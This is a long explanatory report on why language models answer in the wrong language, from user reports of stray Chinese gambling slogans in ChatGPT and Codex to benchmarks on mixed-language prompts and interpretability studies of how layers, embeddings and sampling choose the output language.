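Users reported strange mixtures of languages well before these two cases. In February 2024, ChatGPT began mixing Spanish with English and inventing words, and OpenAI was still looking for the cause when The Washington Times (2024) covered it. A longer series of reports began in January 2026. Rosztoczy wrote on OpenAI's user forum, in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, that Codex had put Chinese gambling phrases into its messages and into a file. A typical phrase was 天天中彩票, "win the lottery every day".

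The phrases often appeared when a model should have called a tool. One developer received an endless stream of Chinese and Thai from GPT-5.2 instead of a tool call. The thread *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes the same problem with GPT-5.4, in a product people were already using to update insurance records.

By August, ordinary users were seeing the phrases too, in the titles that ChatGPT generates for conversations, according to *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. On 16 October, the physicist Pinheiro had been discussing human creativity with ChatGPT entirely in Portuguese when a notification arrived containing 彩在线 (*Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*, 2026). The first character can refer to lotteries, and the last two mean "online".

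Both articles report that OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the problem in late July. 爱范儿 adds that the staff expected future models to fix it. OpenAI did not give a cause, so the existing explanations are guesses, some better supported than others.

Users noticed some circumstances that may matter. One person in Rosztoczy's thread saw Chinese only in long conversations with GPT-5.3-Codex, and saw none when they gave an older model the same task. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a developer could no longer reproduce the fault after removing two settings that restricted tool calls, but wondered if this was a coincidence.

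In one log in Rosztoczy's thread, the English word "Commentary" appears next to a tool's name, apparently as a label. Elsewhere in that log the label is half Telugu and half English, and another user's log has the Armenian word for "commentary" beside a tool's name. The model seems to have produced words with the right meaning in the wrong language. 爱范儿 noticed something similar in the titles, where one about filling in a person's education ended with part of the Armenian word for "level". These intrusions are not random characters, although a link in meaning is much harder to see for the lottery slogans.

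爱范儿 supposes that a separate, smaller model writes the titles and sometimes keeps generating tokens after a title is complete. It attributes the slogans to the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can use. OpenAI introduced a new vocabulary with GPT-4o in May 2024. A program builds such a list by merging strings of characters that recur often in a large body of text, and gambling sites repeat their slogans so often that whole slogans became single tokens. If OpenAI then removed those sites from the text it used to train the model, the model would have learned almost nothing about where the slogans belong. 爱范儿 suspects that they appear when the model is already producing gibberish.

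There is good evidence that the slogans are in the vocabulary. Pinheiro cites a 2025 paper by Qingjie Zhang and colleagues, who looked at the tokens with more than two Chinese characters in a GPT vocabulary and linked over 23% of them to pornography or online gambling. As Pinheiro points out, they did not show that these tokens cause the stray phrases. The vocabulary alone also can't explain the timing, because it dates from 2024 and this series of reports dates from 2026. Something else must have changed in between.

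One of the spoiled titles may show which language a model was reasoning in. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and users normally don't see them. When 爱范儿's writer asked ChatGPT for a comic, the title included a word for "picture" in Kannada, an Indian language, followed by the English words "Wait must Chinese 1-4 words". This looks like leaked reasoning. If so, the model was reasoning in English about a title that had to be in Chinese and one to four words long, and the title it produced broke both rules.

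Reasoning in another language isn't necessarily a fault. Oh and colleagues cite research on models that mix languages in their intermediate steps, including whether this helps them solve problems. Such reasoning counts as language confusion here when the user sees it.

### What users are in a position to notice

Almost all of these reports concern language, partly because language is what users can see. A guest would notice at once if Marta answered in English or greeted them in Thai, but a guest who was promised the room for 120 euros would have no reason to complain and no way of knowing about the rule against it. The hotel knows the rule, but its staff would have to read the Spanish conversations to find the breach. Engineers can therefore learn from complaints that models change language unasked, and sometimes find the cause, but complaints are a poor guide to whether models still follow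 their system prompts afterwards.

Multilingual users also avoid languages they expect an assistant to handle badly, according to interviews and other work by Yunjae Choi, Minha Lee and Sangsu Lee (2023), cited by Bush and colleagues. A chatbot that was very poor in Papiamentu might therefore receive few messages in it, and few complaints. The study in Curaçao and Aruba may also have missed some failures. Of the 64 students who began the first conversation, 22 did not complete the study, and anyone who gave up because the chatbot kept using the wrong language would be among them.

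Checking every reply in a complete set of conversations against every rule would give a true failure rate for those users, but it might not explain the failures. The students chose their own languages, and they used more Papiamentu/o in the second conversation, which was about food. If the chatbot had broken more rules in Papiamentu/o, the cause could have been the language, the topic or the order of the conversations. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to send the chatbot the same messages about food in both languages.

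## Experiments on which language a model answers in

Experiments can separate these causes because researchers write the messages and change one feature at a time. Most use single messages rather than whole conversations, and their results conflict. Models in the older experiments answer in English when they should use another language, while models in a newer one avoid English when they should use it.

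### The Language Confusion Benchmark

In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues built the Language Confusion Benchmark, the first systematic test of whether a model answers in the right language. It covers 15 languages. Its 2,600 monolingual prompts don't name a reply language, so the model should answer in the language of the prompt. Its 4,500 cross-lingual prompts are in English and ask for a reply in one of the other 14 languages, for example with "Respond in French" at the start.

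These are some of the line-level pass rates, the share of replies with no line in the wrong language:

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 failed mostly by answering in English. Llama 3 passed on none of the Korean questions and only 31% of the German ones, even though German is a common language. Stray words were less of a problem for most models. In languages with a non-Latin script, GPT-4o's word-level pass rate was 99.7% on monolingual prompts and 98.1% on cross-lingual ones.

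Cross-lingual requests were harder, especially when they included several other instructions. One example is a request for a list of statistical techniques from a text, five fill-in-the-blank questions and a 100-word summary, all in Turkish. GPT-4o's pass rate was 82.1% on complex prompts like this and 97.4% on a set of simple ones. Complex prompts are also longer, but Marchisio and colleagues found no clear effect of length. The position of the language instruction had some effect. Command R passed about 85% of the time when the instruction was a separate sentence, but 69% when it was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

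Much of the tendency to answer in English came from post-training. Llama 2 passed on 98.5% of monolingual prompts in six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese, before post-training and on 6.0% afterwards. Command R's pass rate instead rose from 85.9% to 99.6%.

To test whether English training examples were responsible, Marchisio and colleagues post-trained the raw-text version of Command R. With English examples alone, its monolingual pass rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8%, and further training on people's preferences between English replies lowered it to 74.3%. When the examples were instead 90% English and 10% other languages, the rate rose to 98.3%.

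They also looked at the points where Command R slipped into English while answering 15 Chinese questions. At each step, the software randomly draws the next token from a shortlist of the most probable ones. The shortlist held 3.6 tokens on average where a slip began and 1.6 elsewhere. In one case, the software drew the English word "called", which was only the third most likely choice, with a 22% chance of selection. There were only nine slips, but they suggest that a slip is more likely where several continuations are plausible.

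### Newer models, with the reply language named

Researchers still use the 2024 benchmark but don't all count errors the same way. *TLPO* (2026), a study of four small models, scores replies twice, once treating English words as neutral and once counting any unwanted English as an error. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pass rate with a measure based on how output is distributed across languages, and connects the patterns to similarities between the languages.

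*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) separates the language of the instruction, the language of the material and the language of the reply, which the 2024 benchmark partly combined. Zhan, Hu and colleagues wrote 90 short tasks in English, Spanish and Chinese. A task might give a notice that a meeting has moved and ask for the new room. Each of the three roles can be filled by any of the three languages, so every task has 27 versions, for a total of 2,430 prompts. They gave these prompts to 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without a system prompt.

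The language of the reply mattered most:

| Reply language | Right language | Right meaning | Format rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% | 94.2% | 88.7% |
| Spanish | 89.0% | 88.5% | 87.3% |
| Chinese | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.8% |

The format rules include keeping to one sentence and avoiding a banned word. Models followed them about equally well in all three languages, even though they chose the right language less often outside English. But they followed the format rules less often when only the reply had to be in a different language (86.0% of cases) than when the instruction, material and reply were all in one language (91.0%).

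The language scores are strict. A Chinese reply that says "Room 327" fails because "Room" is English, while "327" alone passes. Models often kept English words such as "Room", "Building" and "Hall" in Spanish replies. Few hotel guests would mind seeing "Room 327" in a Chinese sentence, so a failure is often much less serious than a reply entirely in English.

### How OLA tested mixed messages

The 2024 benchmark leaves out messages that mix languages. Oh and colleagues designed OLA for these, using Korean and English. They started with 199 English prompts from the 2024 benchmark and 100 Korean prompts from real chatbot logs, excluding any that asked for a translation or named a reply language. GPT-4o then replaced some nouns and noun phrases with their equivalents in the other language but kept the original grammar and word order. One resulting prompt was "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업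 세트 before the main 운동?", where the Korean phrases mean "warm-up set" and "exercise".

Three native speakers of English and three of Korean judged which language a reply should use. In a pilot, annotators had disagreed about requests such as "Write an essay" because the language of the word "essay" affected which language they expected. Oh and colleagues therefore rewrote these requests as questions. They kept a prompt only if at least two annotators agreed on the reply language, which left 258 prompts with English grammar and 279 with Korean grammar. They call these prompts the simple setting.

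In the complex setting, an instruction in one language comes with a text in the other. Oh and colleagues took 60 kinds of instruction from real logs. Half, such as questions about the text, call for a reply in the instruction's language, and the rest, such as requests to edit or continue the text, call for a reply in the text's language. The researchers again used the annotators' agreement to decide which to keep. Each remaining instruction appears in ten prompts with different texts, before the text in half of them and after it in the rest, for a total of 1,110 prompts.

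The five models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Qwen 2.5, EXAONE 4 and OLMo 3.1. Their pass rates ranged from 60.9% to 85.8% in the simple setting and from 57.9% to 68.0% in the complex one. When Oh and colleagues added an instruction such as "Respond in Korean", every model was close to perfect, so the models could write in either language even though they often used the wrong one without the instruction.

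### Avoiding English

In the simple setting, models correctly answered over 99% of the sentences with Korean grammar in Korean, but they also answered many sentences with English grammar in Korean, and these made up nearly all of the errors. A program that always replied in Korean would pass on 52% of the simple prompts (279 of 537), so a score of 60.9% is only about 9 percentage points better.

Oh and colleagues repeated the test with Chinese and Indonesian phrases. This is how often each model answered in English when the sentence had English grammar:

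| Model | With Korean phrases | With Chinese phrases | With Indonesian phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.2% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 71.7% | 79.4% | 44.4% |
| EXAONE 4 | 49.0% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 54.3% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

The Korean figures are two to four points lower here than elsewhere in the same paper, but the pattern is the same. In the reverse case, with English phrases in a Chinese sentence, GPT-5.1 answered in Chinese 99.3% of the time. However, native speakers did not judge the Chinese and Indonesian prompts. Oh and colleagues checked the grammar themselves and assumed that people would again expect a reply in the language the grammar came from.

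The test did not include Spanish, but Marta could face the same problem. A guest might write, "Is the *desayuno* included with the *habitación doble*?", an English sentence with the Spanish words for "breakfast" and "double room", perhaps copied from the hotel's website. If GPT-5.1 treats Spanish as it treats Chinese, it will usually answer in Spanish. Marta's rule to reply in the guest's language might not prevent this, because it doesn't specify which language the guest is using, and the near-perfect scores came from prompts that named a language.

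### What the choice depends on

Oh and colleagues looked for features of the English sentences that predicted a Korean reply. One was the share of Korean letters in the prompt. The larger that share, the more often models answered in Korean.

All five models were also significantly more likely to answer in the language of the final word, even when that word belonged to a short inserted phrase. For example, the question about warm-up sets ends in a Korean word, which makes a Korean answer more likely although the grammar is English. The language of the first word had no comparable effect. This fits the prediction from priming that a reply follows the language of the most recent words.

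Both findings are correlations, since Oh and colleagues did not test versions of the same sentence that differed only in the last word. Script can't be the whole explanation. Indonesian uses the same alphabet as English, yet GPT-5.1 answered in English only 16.9% of the time when an English sentence contained Indonesian phrases.

Weaker understanding of mixed messages does not seem enough to explain why GPT-5.1 chose the wrong language for nine in ten sentences with Chinese phrases. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that three commercial models answered mixed questions less accurately than English ones, with F1 scores lower by 1.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 7.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

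Oh and colleagues told the models to decide on a reply language, explain the choice briefly and then answer. This did not solve the problem, and most models did considerably worse in the simple setting. On average, more than 92% of the replies used the language the model had just chosen, so most of the errors came from the choice of language.

### What post-training changed in OLA

For Qwen and OLMo, Oh and colleagues could compare the models before and after post-training. Versions trained on example dialogues and preferred replies answered in Korean more often, including when they should have used English. Versions trained with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, moved partly back towards English. Oh and colleagues suggest that models may get those answers right more reliably in English.

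Post-training also made OLMo more likely to mix in characters from an unrelated script. Among replies to sentences with Korean grammar, the share containing such characters rose from 0.2% in the raw-text model to 1.9%, 7.8% and 10.3% in successive stages of training. Most of the stray characters were Russian. In a reply about Liberation Day, OLMo wrote "colonialism" partly in Cyrillic and partly in Korean letters, and the mixture still sounds roughly like the Russian word when read aloud.

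### When retrieved documents are in another language

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to the conversation before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If Marta's guest asks about the sea-view room in Spanish, the hotel's search tool may return a description in English.

In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) tested which language a model answers in, using three sets of 1,000 questions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. They kept the question, the instructions and four worked examples in one language and changed only the language of the retrieved passages. The prompt told the model which language to use. The models were Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both small and from 2024.

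For Chinese questions, the share of replies in Chinese fell from 92.0% with Chinese passages to 68.4% with English ones. Passages in other languages affected English replies the least. When a model did not reply in the requested language, it usually replied in English, even if the passages were in Arabic or Russian and the prompt contained no English. Copying the language of the passages would not produce this result.

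The worked examples improved answers but increased the drift. For Russian questions, they nearly doubled a score for overlap with the correct answer, from 0.193 to 0.373, while the share of replies in Russian fell from 99.1% to 89.5%. Many replies began in the right language and switched partway through the reasoning. Li, Xu and Xie think English words become more likely as the reasoning continues because they are so common in training text.

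Much of this drift was fairly minor. The most common type, at 55% to 74% of cases, was a different spelling or transliteration of a name. Replies could also be correct but in the wrong language. Translating Llama's drifted replies back into Chinese raised their overlap with the correct answers from 0.182 to 0.263. A guest who reads only Spanish would still have trouble with an accurate reply in English.

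A stray sentence in another language can also lead a model to switch from English. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) placed one Hindi sentence before each of 500 English trivia questions. They wrote in the sentence that it was irrelevant and that the model should ignore it. They also instructed the model, in an English system prompt, to answer with a short phrase. Llama 3.1 8B used Hindi script in 58.2% of its replies, while four other small models did so in at most 1.2%.

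Most of those answers were right in substance. Llama had answered 148 of the affected questions correctly without the Hindi sentence, and 120 of its answers were still correct in Hindi script, such as "Colombia" spelled in Hindi letters. A scoring program that checked only for the English spelling would count all 120 as factual errors. The same scoring problem could affect any study that compares a model's performance across languages.

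### Requests to reason in another language

Some reasoning models show users their intermediate steps. A Spanish-speaking student who wants to learn from these steps needs them in Spanish. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether Alibaba's Qwen3 models would write these steps in the user's language.

They used problems from mathematics competitions. In the main test, the problem and the request to reason in a given language were both in that language. In a smaller test, the problem was in English, and the request came after it in the language it asked for. These are the shares of Qwen3-4B's replies with most of the reasoning in the requested language:

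| Requested language | Problem also in that language | Problem in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Spanish | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| French | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Arabic | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Russian | 99.2% | 4.2% |

Qwen3-4B could reason in Chinese, and did when asked to after a Chinese problem, but it ignored the same request after an English one. When asked to reason in Spanish, French or Arabic, it reasoned in English whether the problem was in that language or in English. A lack of mathematical ability doesn't explain this, because across the five languages it solved 90.6% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts, only slightly below its 92.9% in English.

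Unlike in OLA's results, the last words of the prompt had almost no effect on the language of the reasoning, even though they were in the requested language. The final words may affect the language of an ordinary answer more than the language of reasoning, or they may matter less when the prompt contains a long English problem.

Hongyang Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B further on worked solutions in six languages. When the problem and request were in the same language, the average share of reasoning in the requested language rose from 39.8% to 99.4% across the five languages other than English. Training that model further with a reward only for correct answers cut the share to 8.7%. In a separate run where the reward also took language into account, the share stayed high, at 99.8%, and accuracy was about the same as with the first reward. They ran each kind of training once and some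 other settings differed, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 91 points.

The extra training did not teach the model to follow the request in general. After an English problem, the version trained with the language reward still reasoned in Chinese, Spanish, French or Arabic no more than 2.5% of the time.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

Most of these experiments found a bias towards English, but OLA found a strong bias away from it. The direction of the error doesn't depend on the models' age alone. Some evidence suggests that older models favour English. The 2024 benchmark tested older models, and Qwen 2.5, the oldest model in OLA, answered in English more often than the others when a sentence contained Korean or Chinese phrases. But Llama 3.1 8B, also from 2024, answered English questions in Hindi, and the newer Qwen3-4B reasoned in English about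 Spanish problems.

The kind of prompt explains more. A test can detect a pull away from English only if its prompts contain another language but should be answered in English. The 2024 benchmark has no such prompts, since its English questions contain only English, and every model passed on at least 98.5% of those. GPT-4o might have answered mixed sentences in Korean, as GPT-5.1 did, but the benchmark would not have shown it. The two studies have no models in common, so their results can't settle this.

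Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 both wrongly used English with some prompts and wrongly used another language with others. Llama 3.1 sometimes answered in English when an English prompt asked for another language, but wrote in Hindi after a stray Hindi sentence. Qwen 2.5 drifted into English when given retrieved passages, but answered some English sentences in Korean. The experiments used different sizes of each model, so the comparison isn't exact, but neither family seems to simply favor or avoid English.

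English in the prompt doesn't account for every error. Llama 3 answered Korean questions in English even when the prompt contained no English, and Qwen3-4B similarly reasoned in English about Arabic problems. These errors must come from a bias toward English that the models acquired in training.

Post-training can make a model more or less likely to use English. Training on English examples made Command R slip into English more often. Qwen3-4B had learned to reason in other languages, but it returned to English when it was rewarded only for correct answers. In OLA, training on dialogues and preferred replies moved Qwen and OLMo towards Korean. The direction presumably depends on which replies the training rewards.

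This suggests how fixing the older problem could have caused the newer one. Suppose developers stop a model from answering Korean questions in English by adding many Korean dialogues to its training. If few of the added messages mix languages, the model can learn to reply in Korean whenever a message contains any Korean. It would then do very well on the 2024 benchmark and badly on OLA. Oh and colleagues suspect a similar cause, that most mixed messages in the training data receive replies in the language other than English. They also changed OLMo's choices with only about a thousand further examples, which suggests that the tendency is not hard to change.

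OLMo would be a good model for testing this explanation because its developers publish its training data. Researchers could count how often mixed messages in that data receive English replies, retrain the model with more of these exchanges, and run both benchmarks on each version. If the explanation is right, scores on English sentences with Korean phrases should rise without the model going back to answering Korean questions in English.

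These experiments don't establish whether the pull away from English persists in newer models. None includes a model from the last months of 2026. Zhan and colleagues tested the newest models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with the reply language named. OLA's models also did well when the reply language was named, so good results there don't show which language GPT-5.4 would use to answer an English sentence that contains a few words of Chinese.

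## How the output language is chosen inside the model

OLA's models could write in both English and Korean but often used the wrong one, so something goes wrong between reading a message and writing the reply. Studies of models' internal calculations suggest a rough order: the middle of a model works largely with meanings that several languages share, the last part turns them into words of one language, and the software then draws a token from the resulting probabilities. A reply can end up in the wrong language at either of the last two steps.

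A model is a stack of layers, usually several dozen. When Marta's guest asks "¿Con quién hablo?", the model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer adds to each vector, partly using information from the vectors of earlier tokens. This is how an English system prompt can affect the answer to a Spanish question. After the last layer, the model compares the last token's vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The comparison gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the software converts the logits into probabilities.

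### Shared meaning in the middle layers

For *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models the same exam questions in English and five other languages and compared the vectors at each layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, the similarity from layer 6 to layer 55 was about 0.99 between the English and Spanish versions and just under 0.9 between the English and Hindi versions. The versions moved slightly apart only after layer 55, where words in the question's language also started becoming more likely.

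High similarity is fairly weak evidence of shared meaning, because averaged vectors can be similar even when the sentences are unrelated. Activation patching is a more direct test, in which researchers copy a vector from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used this method on questions that a model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They took the vector at the last token of the successful prompt and wrote it over the matching vector in the failed run, one layer at a time. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, this gave 22% correct answers at layer 16, about chance for four options, and 71% at layer 17. A vector from a different question gave only 26%, so the copied vector must have carried something specific to the question.

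The answers were letters from A to D, which are the same in every language, so this test alone might show only that the letter transferred. But in a translation task, sentence-specific content also began to transfer at layer 17, although the improvement was small.

Qian and Scherrer also copied vectors between translation prompts that asked for different output languages. From around layer 16, a vector from a prompt asking for English switched most outputs to English, and one from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. Separating closely related languages, such as Swedish and one of the two written forms of Norwegian, took until layer 24. These are the layers at which each effect began in three models:

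| Model | Total layers | Output switches to English | Content carries over | Related languages separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer conclude that models start from a default of English, add the content one layer later and settle on the final language near the end. The order was the same in all three models. However, the vectors behind the early switch to English came from prompts that asked for English. They show how early such a request can take effect, but they don't show that a Spanish reply passes through English.

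The late stage is also less certain than the table suggests. Copying the last token's vector changed the output in at most 12% of cases with closely related languages, so the choice between such languages probably depends in large part on other tokens' vectors. All three models were trained only on raw text, without the post-training that teaches a chatbot which language to reply in.

### Do models pass through English?

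Researchers can also examine a middle layer with the logit lens, which scores that layer's vector against the vocabulary as if it had come from the last layer. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough idea of what the vector represents.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the logit lens to four open models. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the middle layers gave "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Small grammatical words such as *du* and *le* did not appear in English first.

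Each model then generated 720 sentences, and its middle layers were checked for the English equivalent of each word. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Aya was trained on 23 languages, far more than the others.

An English word could appear in the middle layers without affecting the output, so Schut and colleagues also tried steering. They subtracted the vector for one idea, such as "hate", from the vector for its opposite, "love", and added the difference to the model's vectors to push the text towards love. Vectors made from English sentences were generally better at steering text in another language towards a topic than vectors made from sentences in that language. This suggests the model selects the topic in terms close to English.

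These models may default to English in their middle layers simply because they saw it most in training. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites work in which models trained mainly on Japanese default to Japanese in those layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared representations form even when no language dominates the training text. This suggests that English shapes the shared representations but isn't required for them to form.

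In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) question the logit lens, using three probes to examine the same vectors. The first was the plain logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer, learned by predicting the model's last layer. The third checks which language's typical vectors a given vector most resembles, without using words. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the plain lens found much more English than the other two, though the size of the gap depended on the model.

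Bayazit and colleagues say they can't tell which probe is right, because nobody can observe a model's hidden language directly. Each probe has a plausible bias. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may show the language of the reply too early. The geometric probe is trained on vectors for text in each language, so it may be detecting traces of the question's language. The plain lens can only output tokens from the vocabulary, so it would have to show even a concept that belongs to no language as some word. That word may often be English because English is so common in the training text.

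Changing the vectors gives better evidence than reading them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a probe that estimates how a change in a middle layer affects the words a model says later. They asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the probe showed the English word "big" in the middle layers. When they replaced the parts of the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The part labeled with an English word therefore helped produce the Chinese answer, although it could represent size in general rather than the English word.

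Some models also translate into English openly. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Qwen3 used half of its tool calls for translation. Removing the translation tool made the agents act less consistently across languages, especially those that had used it more. Models still translated when instructed which language to reason in, and two models did not follow such an instruction more than 99% of the time.

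The evidence as a whole supports shared representations across languages that are often closer to English than to other languages, especially in models trained mostly on English. It doesn't show that a model composes an English reply and translates it. Shared representations should help a model apply an English system prompt, because the middle layers would represent the ban on price promises and the guest's Spanish question in a similar way, whether that form is English or language-neutral.

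### Where the conversion fails

A confusion point is where a reply first moves into an unintended language. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied these points in Llama 3 8B, which often answers in English when it shouldn't. They gave the model questions from the 2024 Language Confusion Benchmark and used fastText, a language identification program, to find the first wrong-language token in each reply.

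For Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, they applied the tuned lens just before each confusion point. At every layer, they counted how many of the ten most likely tokens were English and how many were in the language of the question, and added up each group's probabilities. They did the same for replies that stayed in the right language.

English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both successful and failed replies. In the last few layers, the right language overtook English only in the successful ones. Since the replies looked much alike until then, the model seems to fail at converting to the reply's language rather than at understanding the question.

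Nie and colleagues then looked for the neurons involved. A neuron here is a small unit in a layer that adds its own contribution to the vector. They measured its importance by how much that contribution raised the probability of the token at the confusion point:

importance = log(probability with the neuron's contribution) − log(probability without it)

If a neuron's contribution raises the probability of an English token from 0.10 to 0.20, the neuron's importance is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers scored all 14,336 neurons of this type in each layer and kept the 300 highest-scoring ones for each reply. Most were in the final layers. The method somewhat favors those layers because it measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output, not its influence through later neurons.

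A developer gave Llama 3 8B further training on multilingual conversations, and it rarely used the wrong language afterwards. On the same questions, most of the neurons that had mattered at confusion points in the original model were much less important in this version. Switching off 100 neurons chosen by this comparison made the original model use the right language more often, which is evidence that these neurons help cause the failure.

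### When longer vectors get higher scores

Even if the last layers do their job, the final scores can favor the wrong language. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, traced some errors to the stored vectors that the model compares with its final vector. These stored vectors are called output embeddings. The logit of a token is the dot product of the two vectors, which depends on their lengths and on the angle between them:

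logit of token *i* = h · eᵢ = ‖h‖ × ‖eᵢ‖ × cos(h, eᵢ)

Here *h* is the model's final vector and *eᵢ* is the embedding of token *i*. The cosine between them measures how well the token fits what the model has computed. At a given step, the length of *h* is the same for every token, but the length of *eᵢ*, its norm, varies. If two tokens have the same positive cosine, the one with the longer embedding gets the higher logit.

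Zhang and colleagues took the 5% of tokens with the longest embeddings in each model and checked which scripts they belonged to. If embedding length were unrelated to script, about 5% of each script's tokens would be in this set.

| Model | Latin alphabet | Chinese and Japanese | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.0% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
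| GPT-OSS | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The other scripts, including Hebrew and Thai, had fewer long embeddings than the Latin alphabet in every model. Chinese and Japanese had an advantage only in Qwen's models, whose developers are Chinese.

In a poster for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Zhang and colleagues show how embedding length can affect a translation from English into Hebrew. Partway through a sentence, Qwen3-8B gave the Chinese word 更加 ("even more") a probability of 26.2% and the best Hebrew token 20.4%. The Chinese token's embedding was 53% longer (1.64 versus 1.07), so it could reach a similar logit with only about two thirds of the Hebrew token's cosine. When they divided each logit by the length of the token's embedding, the Hebrew token's probability rose to 43.8% and no Chinese token remained in the top ten.

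They say this bias explains only some errors. It can't explain confusion between English and Chinese in Qwen's models, where both languages have many long embeddings, or between two languages that both have short ones. It also does little to explain Marta's case, because English and Spanish belong to the same group in the table.

### The draw

The software converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. A setting called temperature, *T*, divides the logits first. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one in the right language with a logit of 4 and one in the wrong language with a logit of 2:

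probability of the wrong language = e^(2/T) ÷ (e^(4/T) + e^(2/T))

At a temperature of 1, this is 7.4 ÷ (54.6 + 7.4), or 0.12. A lower temperature widens the gap between the tokens and a higher one narrows it. The last column shows what happens if the logits are the other way round:

| Temperature | Wrong language, if its logit is 2 | Wrong language, if its logit is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
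| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

A low temperature prevents slips only where a token in the right language already ranks first. Zhang and colleagues looked at places where Qwen3-8B's candidates for the next token included one in the wrong language. The wrong-language token ranked first in 57% of these places, and always choosing the most likely token would have produced an error there. But a token in the right language was among the top three in 99% of all these places.

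A risk of 0.12 at every token would make most replies unreadable. Real risks are usually far smaller, but they add up over a long reply. If the chance of a slip is 0.0005 per token, the chance of at least one in 400 tokens is:

1 − 0.9995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

About 18% of replies that long would contain a slip. One of Marta's three-sentence replies might have 60 tokens, which lowers the figure to 3%. The calculation assumes that every token is equally likely to be a slip, but Marchisio and colleagues found that slips tend to occur where several continuations are plausible.

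### How one slip can carry the rest of the reply

An English slip makes further English words more likely, because most of the model's training text stays in one language from one word to the next. Each additional English word makes English more likely still, and the model has no separate step to go back and remove the mistake.

Nie and colleagues replaced the wrong-language token at each confusion point in Llama 3 8B's replies with the token that the multilingual version produced for the same prompt. The average share of replies with every line in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. For Spanish it rose from 73.0% to 94.3%, and for Turkish from 33.0% to 50.0%. Changing one token was often enough to keep the rest of the reply in the right language, although many replies must have switched to the wrong language again later.

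After a slip into the wrong language, the rest of the reply does not always follow. In the Hebrew translation, Qwen3-8B wrote the Chinese word 更加 in the middle of a sentence, where the Hebrew before it could counteract the slip, and then went back to Hebrew. The start of a reply is probably the worst place for a slip because no earlier part of the reply can counteract it. If Marta's first word at turn 6 is "Good", it follows five English exchanges, and only the guest's two questions are in Spanish.

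### Are the rules separate from the language?

If the model computed the content of its reply and the language completely separately, the middle layers would determine that it refuses the 120 euros, and the last layers would determine only whether the refusal came out in English or Spanish. Changing the language would then not affect adherence. If the same calculations handled both, changing the language could also weaken adherence to the rules.

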